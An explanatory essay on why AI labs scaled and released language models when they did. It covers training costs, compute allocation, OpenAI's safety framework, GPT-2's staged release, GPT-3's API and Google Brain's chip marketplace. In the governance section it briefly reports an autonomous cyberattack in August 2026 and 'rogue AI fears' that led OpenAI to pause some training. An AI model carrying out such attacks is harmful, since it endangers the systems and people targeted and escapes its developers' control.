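# Why AI labs scaled and released language models early or late

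## What a lab decides when it scales or releases a model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast quantity of writing to predict text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The labs that build the most advanced models have shared most of their basic ideas since 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind almost every later language model, but they acted on those ideas years apart. OpenAI staked its future on large language models, while Google's research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, divided their effort among many approaches. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, when Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but would not release it. Four years later, OpenAI itself was pausing work on some models because it feared what they might do.

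### Training and what it costs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data. The model uses a long list of numbers, its parameters, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, the lab feeds text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on an estimated 4 billion tokens. GPT-4, from 2023, was trained on almost 13 trillion, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

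Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data and computing power (compute) to make it more capable. Compute is the expensive part. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, the cloud company Lambda estimated that it had cost over $4.6 million to train, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later put GPT-4's training cost at more than $100 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. By then, the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. These estimates count only energy and wear on the chips, so they imply a lower figure for GPT-4 than Altman's. In an older breakdown of development costs, which also include salaries, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67% to hardware, 29 to 49% to research staff and 2 to 6% to energy.

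The arithmetic behind such estimates is short. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = (operations in the run ÷ operations one chip completes in an hour) × price of a chip-hour

They assume that chips in pre-training reach 15 to 35% of their rated speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Suppose a hypothetical run needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses chips that are rated at 989 trillion operations a second, reach 30% of that speed and cost $2 an hour. Each chip would complete about 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would need 47 million chip-hours and cost about $94 million. With 20,000 chips, it would take more than three months.

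### One large run or many small experiments

For those three months nobody else can use the chips. The same chip-hours would be enough for a thousand experiments, each a thousandth the size of the run, and many researchers at the lab have experiments they want to run.

The large run also depends on experiments, because a lab cannot rehearse it at full size. Researchers try a recipe on several small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. They then extrapolate to the large run. In a podcast that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that a lab wants to know it has the algorithm right before it places the large bet. A lab whose runs are many times larger loses many times more when a risky idea fails, and Epoch AI suggests that this may keep the richest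 labs close to recipes they have already tried.

Experiments take most of the money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. To see whether other labs were similar, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Compared with that spending, the estimated training cost of the models each lab released about a quarter later was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure shares of dollars rather than of operations performed. Still, committing to scaling evidently involves much more than paying for the largest run. A lab also has to decide which experiments to fund in the years before, and its leaders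 have to decide whether to take chips from other teams once the recipe is ready.

Serving customers takes chips, so a popular release can leave a lab with less capacity for everything else. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because demand for its Astra model had strained its supply, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and around $2.7 billion on answering users' requests, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

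A lab inside a large company also has to share computing power with the company's other businesses, so the parent's wealth is a poor guide to what the lab could train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and part of the rest ran systems that recommend content. DeepMind may have had no more compute than OpenAI. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 split the chips about equally between frontier AI and recommending posts and advertisements.

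### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

A lab decides separately whether to commit compute to a large model and whether to release one, which means giving people outside the lab access to it. Google, for example, trained LaMDA and kept it internal. A lab can also build a product on a model it already has, with little new training.

Scaling a model and releasing one carry different risks. A lab that scales commits chips and researchers' time based on a guess about what a bigger model will do. If the guess is wrong, the lab loses the money, but few outsiders need to know. A lab that releases a model is publicly associated with whatever it produces, and shows rivals what is possible. Research directors argue over chips, while a release also concerns lawyers, product managers and whoever looks after the existing business. A lab can therefore be early on one decision and late on the other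 in the same year.

The decisions affect each other. OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait for a bigger run.

### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in detail who makes these decisions. It is an example of a safety framework, a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, internal use or release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they name makes the decision. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This process applies differently to internal use than to release.

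1. Training. Research leaders allot the chips and can end a run that is going badly. OpenAI's top executives can also stop one on safety grounds, and the framework commits them to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until they have specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause some training in August 2026, after an autonomous cyberattack, as told in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).
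2. Internal use. The lab's own staff work with the model, before release or without one. Executives can withhold it from them. OpenAI's framework requires a review of any agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, that substantially advances the frontier, even if it never leaves the company.
3. Limited access. A few partners, outside testers or paying developers get the model. Testers can report a fault but seldom have the power to block a launch; that stays with the lab's executives and board, unless a contract gives a partner a say. OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review certain models before release.
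4. General release. Anyone may use the model, sometimes as a research preview, a public release that the lab describes as an experiment so that people expect less of it. The chief executive gives the final approval and the board can overrule it. Afterwards a lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall one whose parameters it has let people download.

In a staged release, a lab releases a model one size at a time or to one group of users at a time, so that it can see problems at each step before taking the next.

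The steps have no fixed order, and the controls on the early ones are newer than those on the late ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which restated the company's practices for regulators in May, made acceptable risk a condition of continued development and internal use as well as of release. But the advisory group has no formal veto at any step. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and may decide without it. The person responsible for the company's revenue therefore also makes the final decision on safety, unless the board intervenes.

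### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it gives correct and acceptable answers in ordinary use. A lab can therefore rate the same model high on capability and low on reliability.

Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. A researcher who asks five times to see whether the model can do it at all will get at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. A customer who needs five right answers in a row will get them with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the same model can show the researcher that a capability exists and still be too unreliable for the customer to use.

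Language models make this gap worse because their hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, read as smoothly as their correct answers. Volume also matters because a service that gives a million answers a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes 10,000 errors daily, and one error on the front page is enough to cause a scandal.

An executive may hold a model back because it is too unreliable and would embarrass the company, while a safety reviewer may hold back the same model because it is capable enough to help someone do serious harm. More training may ease the executive's concern but add to the reviewer's. The reviewer cares about the best performance anyone could get out of the model, which is why OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

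### An invented example of release timing

Two firms with equally unreliable models may make different decisions about release. In an example with invented figures, releasing now brings each firm a benefit of $300 million and carries a 10% chance of a damaging public failure. That failure would cost a start-up $100 million but an established firm $10 billion, because the established firm has a trusted name and a large business to lose.

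| Firm and situation | Expected result of releasing | Result of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $300m − 10% of $100m = +$290m | $0 | Release |
| Established firm, no rival product | $300m − 10% of $10bn = −$700m | $0 | Wait |
| Established firm, after a rival launches | −$700m | −$2bn in lost customers | Release |

The start-up would come out ahead by releasing even if failure were certain. The established firm, with no rival, should release only once its chance of failure is below 3%. If a rival then launches and waiting would cost the firm $2 billion in lost customers, the tolerable chance of failure rises to 23%, and the firm releases its model even though the model is no more reliable than it was the week before.

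A rival's launch may also reduce what a failure would cost the established firm. In the first days after ChatGPT appeared, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted that OpenAI would absorb criticism that Google would otherwise have received, and that the public would learn to be sceptical from ChatGPT's mistakes. If that lowered the cost of a failure from $10 billion to $3 billion, the established firm would break even on a release even if it had lost no customers. Someone who knows only that the firm released after its rival cannot tell whether the cost of waiting or the cost of a failure had changed.

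An established firm may also hold back a model to protect its existing products. The business scholar Clayton Christensen used the term "the innovator's dilemma" for the trouble successful companies have with new products that their current customers do not yet want or that earn less than the old ones. Each decision to neglect such a product is sensible at the time, but a newcomer that sells it eventually takes the market. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, applied the idea to search advertising, arguing that a user who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on anything. In the invented example, a chatbot that drew $500 million away from the firm's existing products would turn the $300 million benefit into a $200 million loss, so the firm would keep even a perfectly reliable model off the market. Distinguishing this motive from fear of embarrassment requires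 knowing what the firm's executives were worried about at the time, and the record on that is uneven.

### Kinds of evidence

Court exhibits come closest to showing what a lab's leaders were thinking at the time. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, made public emails that OpenAI's founders wrote to each other before they knew how things would turn out. But lawyers pick exhibits to win a case, so a dispute about control and money produces emails on those subjects. Exhibits also miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down.

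Lying under oath is punishable, so sworn testimony is good evidence for facts that someone could check. Epoch AI notes, for example, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Testimony is weaker evidence of motives, because witnesses prepare with lawyers, answer only what they are asked, and often describe events from years before.

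Company documents vary with their audience. A safety framework sets out what a lab intends to do, which may not be what it did under a deadline. A stock-market prospectus is meant to sell shares, but the company can be sued if it misleads investors, so it also has reason to list every danger it can think of. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged that the company's cloud suppliers are also its competitors and might put their own need for chips first.

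Anonymous reporting covers matters that nobody will discuss on the record, but leaks tend to come from people who lost an argument. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a single unnamed source for its report that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. The claim is plausible, but readers can't judge what the source knew or wanted.

Executives and former employees give the fullest explanations, but theirs are also the least dependable. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told TheWrap that Google worried a great deal about damage to its reputation. He was in a position to know, but he was also explaining why his former employer had failed to launch the product.

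Hindsight affects all recollections from after November 2022, because everyone by then knew that ChatGPT had succeeded. People at OpenAI could remember a gamble as a conviction, and people at Google could remember indecision as prudence or say that they had wanted to launch all along. Dated statements are the best protection against this. The outcome still looked unclear in ChatGPT's first days, when TheWrap judged the threat to Google "somewhat limited". In August 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. None of the training-cost estimates that Poleg charts up to July 2026 comes near that figure, so even Amodei, who had bet his company on scaling, overestimated how fast the cost of a single run would grow.

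## Why OpenAI committed to large language models first, 2016 to 2020

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders committed to buying far more compute, before they had decided to use it for language. OpenAI published some of their emails from that period in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) and more in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit.

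### From ideas to computing power

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that good ideas came from top people. He thought massive clusters of chips were well worth getting but played "a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but there was no way to tell. He thought the field was doing "pretty badly with language".

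By 12 June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that running many at once helped much less. Until recently researchers had been unable to spread a single experiment over many machines, so Google's huge clusters let it run more experiments but not bigger ones, and a university group could keep up. Now several groups had worked out how to combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to be competitive had grown 10 to 100 times.

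Sutskever's evidence came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. OpenAI was training a program to play it through self-play, meaning the program played against copies of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full game would need experiments at least ten times as large. Sutskever wanted ten times as many graphics chips (GPUs) within two months. He described self-play as a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The only language research in his update was on simulated agents that invented their own language. Researchers at Google published the transformer that same month.

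In July Sutskever proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5 to $6 million to run over the next year. He argued that breakthroughs had always come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they were testing when an experiment takes longer, and use a bigger model when it takes less time. He concluded that hardware speed limits what researchers can discover. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

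In the same email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. If these estimates were right, OpenAI owned 0.6% as many GPUs as Brain and was asking for as many as DeepMind had rented for one project. Sutskever was guessing from outside these labs, and he had a reason to make the gap look large because he was asking for money. His estimates are still good evidence of how far behind OpenAI's leaders believed they were.

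In August 2017 the Dota program beat the world's best players one-on-one, and Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The plan still centred on games. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must build its own AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team, and that self-play was the "credible path" for the software. OpenAI's own progress on human language first appears in the published emails in a December 2018 update from Altman. He began with a final Dota tournament and a robot hand, then turned to "fast progress on language", which he hoped would yield short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year. OpenAI had already published its first GPT model, with about 100 million parameters, earlier in 2018, but the founders did not talk about language when they asked for hardware.

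### Paying for the chips

In his July email, Sutskever estimated that the hardware needed for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total, with spending rising exponentially each year. In its 2024 account, OpenAI dated the realisation to early 2017 and said it would need "billions of dollars per year". The sums in the 2017 emails are smaller. That August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others, suggested a first round of $200 million to $1 billion, after Brockman and Sutskever told her that the data centre alone would cost about $100 million. Even that was a lot for a nonprofit that, by OpenAI's count, raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

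The founders, including Musk, agreed that they needed a company that could take investment, but they fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with most of the shares and initial control of the board. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman, who had been close to accepting, wrote that these terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime.

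Both sides of the argument agreed that compute mattered. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk that compute would be necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He pointed out that anyone could copy a published algorithm, so an open lab without Google's scale might be helping Google for free. He recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's revenue to fund its work. Musk agreed, and told the others that OpenAI was otherwise on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". They rejected the plan, and he left in February.

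Brockman's January email had listed trying to remain a nonprofit among OpenAI's principles. By March 2018, according to a note from Zilis in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman was working on a plan for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. In March 2019 OpenAI announced the result, a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP. The nonprofit governed it, and any returns above the investors' cap were supposed to go to humanity.

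Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. It already knew OpenAI as a customer. In 2016 it had offered the lab $60 million of cloud computing for $10 million, and in December 2018 Altman was negotiating to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. As Confino reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email titled "thoughts on OpenAI". Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of his rivals' earlier work, apparently meaning programs that played games. He became concerned when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its own, and Scott judged the company "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in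 the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, and replied that this was "why I want us to do this".

The email became public, heavily redacted, through the US government's antitrust case against Google, which helps explain why it focuses on Google's lead. It is still strong evidence that fear of falling behind Google was one reason for the investment in OpenAI.

OpenAI demonstrated a language model in its final pitch to Microsoft. David Luan, then OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, said in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that he flew to Seattle with Altman and the finance chief to present to Scott, Nadella and Hood. He showed them a slightly enlarged GPT-2 that was a day or two old. He had prepared safe examples, but the executives could also type whatever they liked, and he was up all night worrying about what the model might write back.

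### A few large bets

Part of Luan's job had been to explain how OpenAI differed from Google Brain, other than by being smaller. Most labs at the time did what he called "bottom-up research", in which a researcher and a few friends choose a topic and write a paper. Luan pushed instead for "giant swings and bets". OpenAI's leaders would pick a few scientific results they wanted to demonstrate and do whatever it took to achieve them, whether or not the method was new. He compared leading research to managing a portfolio, because a leader has to move people and chips to the ideas that are working and close down those that are not.

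GPT-2, announced in February 2019, fitted this approach. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT, and OpenAI trained it on more than ten times as much text. But its design was almost standard. Luan helped Alec Radford, the researcher behind the GPT models, finish the paper. They described the model in about a paragraph and expected senior people in the field to complain that nothing in it was new. A lab that judged its staff by the originality of their papers would have had little reason to give such a project a large share of its chips.

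Luan also explained why language overtook games. A program that learns by trial and error has to rediscover everything about the world, whereas a language model starts by imitating what people have already written, which he called "a giant shortcut". His explanation fits Altman's email of December 2018, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI would call its main line of game research complete after the last Dota tournament.

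According to Luan, Sutskever kept insisting that data centres would one day cover the world, but only results made it clear that OpenAI had to pursue computing on a large scale. Luan worried throughout the work on GPT-3 that Google would finish first. Google had more chips and had invented the transformer, and one of the transformer's inventors, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. Luan later worked at Google Brain and concluded that its system of individual chip credits had kept anyone from assembling enough chips for a giant training run.

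He gave this account in 2024, with hindsight, but the emails from 2017 support his claim that OpenAI favoured big experiments early. They do not show that anyone there had yet decided language was the most promising approach.

### What the 2020 scaling law predicted

In January 2020 OpenAI published a formula that made the bet easier to defend. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. Loss is a measure of prediction error. For every token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm and reverse its sign; the average over all tokens is the loss. With enough data and training, it followed this curve:

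L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, where Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. Nc is a fitted constant that depends on how the researchers split text into tokens. Increasing N tenfold from any starting size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5%, and a lab would need about 9,000 times as many parameters to halve the loss.

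| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (the size of GPT-2) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) | 1.60 | 20% |

A research director deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on one run can use such a curve to estimate the gain and compare it with what the same chips might achieve elsewhere. Changing the shape of the network, for instance, was a poor alternative, since Kaplan and colleagues found that making a model deeper or wider at a fixed size barely affected the loss. They also calculated that a lab with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data, which would lower the loss by about 11%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. The curve also helps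 engineers during a large run, because if the loss drifts above it, they know early that something is wrong.

But the curve covered only the sizes the researchers had tested. Forecasting GPT-3's performance meant extrapolating more than a hundredfold, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the improvement must eventually flatten out, though they saw no sign of it yet.

The larger gap is that the formula predicts loss, not useful abilities. Even if loss fell from 1.93 to 1.60 exactly as forecast, nobody could tell from that whether the model could translate or do arithmetic, whether its answers would be true, or whether anyone would pay for them.

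### GPT-3 as a test

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* as a test of whether larger models are better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They thought this "plausible" because loss improved smoothly with scale. GPT-2 had been poor at picking up tasks this way, scoring only 4% on Natural Questions, a question-answering test.

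GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all of its parameters on every token, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, which together took 14% as much compute, by the same paper's figures. Estimates of the cost of training the largest version range from Lambda's $4.6 million to the more than $12 million in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, which is around 1% of Microsoft's investment at most.

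The abilities did improve, though unevenly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, matching or beating the best systems trained for the task that also worked without looking anything up. It could unscramble words and do three-digit sums, but it still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with telling whether one sentence followed from another. Participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Their surprise suggests that OpenAI could hardly have been sure of this result in advance.

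It is hard to say how much the scaling law drove the decision. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also worked on GPT-3, so those making the decision certainly had the forecast. But the two papers came out only four months apart, and OpenAI had believed in big experiments since 2017. OpenAI probably used the law more to decide how large a model to build than whether to build one.

### GPT-2's staged release

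OpenAI had to decide what to do with these models at a time when few people outside the field had heard of them. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, and decided who could use GPT-3 based on the type of user.

| Date | What outsiders could get | What OpenAI said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | People could use the full model to deceive or abuse others at scale |
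| May 2019 | 355 million; larger versions for chosen partners | Many others could already train a model like this one |
| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | All 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers, for approved applicants | OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it |

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing among the misuses OpenAI feared. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to agree on rules for publication.

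GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit. A propagandist could throw away the bad attempts, and researchers at Cornell University imitated this by having a person pick out some of the samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the resulting articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

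Critics objected to both the secrecy and the publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the release strategy could have been much better and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. An open letter in the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, urged the company to publish everything. Others suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient also ran a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse a model before releasing it.

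The term "staged release" dates from May 2019, and MIT Technology Review described the approach as a revision of OpenAI's first position. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than text from the previous, smaller version (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). Others had also released larger models since August, as OpenAI acknowledged, so withholding GPT-2 by then offered very little protection.

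The lack of known misuse does not show whether the caution was worthwhile. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or OpenAI may have missed some misuse, a possibility OpenAI itself raised. The delay may also have helped, since Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, two other developers of language models, adopted staged release for their models.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" for practice. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the text that used the harsher word "disproportionate". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan GPT-2's release, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps, and that the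 step-by-step release foreshadowed the way OpenAI works now (Nolan, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025).

Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement mostly supports his account of the motive. It discussed spam and disinformation and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. It also presented the decision as practice for later models, which OpenAI expected to raise greater concerns of this kind. But it gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions, so Brundage's description of a gradual release fits OpenAI's approach in May better than its approach in February.

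### GPT-3 behind an interface

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened a private test of an API for GPT-3, which it never offered for download. The API let customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping the model on its own machines: selling access would help pay for research, most companies could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing access. OpenAI reviewed every customer's application before launch and was wary of those that let people generate unlimited text on any subject.

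The safety argument had merit, but safety and the need for revenue both favored an API, so the choice does not show which mattered more. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* described the launch as a departure from OpenAI's nonprofit principles. OpenAI answered that commercial products were one way to make sure it had enough money to succeed, the same reasoning that had led to the capped-profit company a year earlier.

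OpenAI reviewed the experience in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022. It had first regarded GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact" and so had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also focused on the wrong risks, capping the length of the model's answers because it expected political disinformation. A trial of longer answers suggested that the cap did little to prevent violations. The hundreds of people it caught misusing GPT-3 included some who were advertising dubious medical products and others who were acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI concluded that it could not have learned this from research alone. By the time the review appeared, it had dropped the waiting list, and people in supported countries could sign up for access.

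## Why Google Brain and DeepMind committed later, 2017 to 2022

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs that summer and OpenAI had 600. Yet Google had no model comparable to GPT-3 when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020.

Google ran two AI labs separately. Brain, in California, grew out of work on neural networks that the engineer Jeff Dean began at Google in late 2011. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014 and that became known for AlphaGo. People who worked at the two labs have since blamed their late commitment to language models on how Brain allocated its chips, the kind of research both labs admired, and what DeepMind's chief executive believed about language. Some of these reasons may apply to only one of the labs.

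### Brain's credit marketplace

In Brain's early years, researchers could get more computing power just by asking. Oriol Vinyals, who joined in about 2012, recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that he would tell Dean his team had run out of processors. Dean would then double the team's capacity by changing a number on an internal website. Dean says exponential growth ended this practice.

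Luan, who came to Brain from OpenAI after GPT-3, told Latent Space that Brain was by then rationing chips through a "brain credit marketplace". Each researcher received credits to spend on chip time, at a rate that depended on supply and demand. One person's credits were enough for ordinary experiments, but anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop their own work.

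Suppose twenty researchers hold equal credits, and one proposes a run that would take all the chips for three months and needs the other nineteen to agree. If each agrees independently with probability 80%, the chance that the run goes ahead is 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%. Even at 95% each, the chance is only 38%. These probabilities are generous, because each colleague would be giving up three months of experiments, and perhaps a paper of their own, for a place in someone else's long author list. The lab might never get the large run, even if it would gain far more from it than from twenty small projects, whereas a research director who controls the chips can approve it alone.

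Luan thought Google's leaders should have decided in favour of Noam Shazeer's plan for a trillion-parameter model. Shazeer already had a decoder-only transformer, the same type of network as GPT, which writes text one token at a time. Luan said Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer "half of all of our TPUs" (Google's own AI chips).

Luan saw the marketplace from the inside only after OpenAI had won, so his account is better evidence of how Brain worked in 2021 than of why it did not build GPT-3 in 2019. He was also running a start-up when he gave the interview, so he had reason to praise small, focused companies. But when Latent Space put his account to Dean in February 2026, Dean said that he would "somewhat agree", and that he had once written a one-page memo telling colleagues they were being stupid to fragment their resources.

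Dean's memo was about a larger split than the one Luan described. Brain had a team working on language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research were building models that also handled images, and DeepMind had its own models, including Chinchilla and Flamingo. Those two date from 2022, so the memo is evidence of fragmentation at the end of the period, not the beginning. Abolishing individual credits would not have fixed this split, because DeepMind had its own leaders, who wanted to leave Google and so had little reason to pool their chips with Brain. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to let the lab go. Reid Hoffman had pledged $1 billion towards its independence.

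Not every project at Brain depended on individual credits. Yi Tay, who joined at the end of 2019, says in Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* that Brain had large efforts organised more or less from above, projects led by a researcher's friends, and researchers' own projects. One of Tay's own was UL2, a language model he started during the December break in 2021, when nobody was around, using the compute he had. He accidentally left it training for a month. It had 20 billion parameters and was, as far as he remembered, the largest model Google had released at the time.

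Few employers would let one person do that. But UL2 was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which had come out more than a year earlier, and less than twice the size of a model Google had trained in 2019. Brain's system was good at giving many people enough chips to try an idea, but training a much larger model took a decision by someone senior.

Such a decision would not have made chips plentiful. In 2026, long after Google had combined its efforts, its researchers were still waiting for chips because the company had sold so much capacity to customers, as The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reported.

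### Nothing to solve and little to publish

The marketplace belonged to Brain, so it cannot explain what DeepMind did. Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* after ChatGPT's success. He assumed that DeepMind had the skill and resources to build GPT-3, but thought it had no reason to want it.

DeepMind liked problems with a clear solution, such as beating the world champion at Go or predicting a protein's shape, where a laboratory can check the answer. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew in advance how long OpenAI would have to train it before the result counted as a success. Godwin thought that question-answering tests failed to capture the eerie experience of using it. When GPT-3 was new, the essayist Gwern had written in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nothing in its scores on the standard language tests would lead a reader to expect such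 inventive writing.

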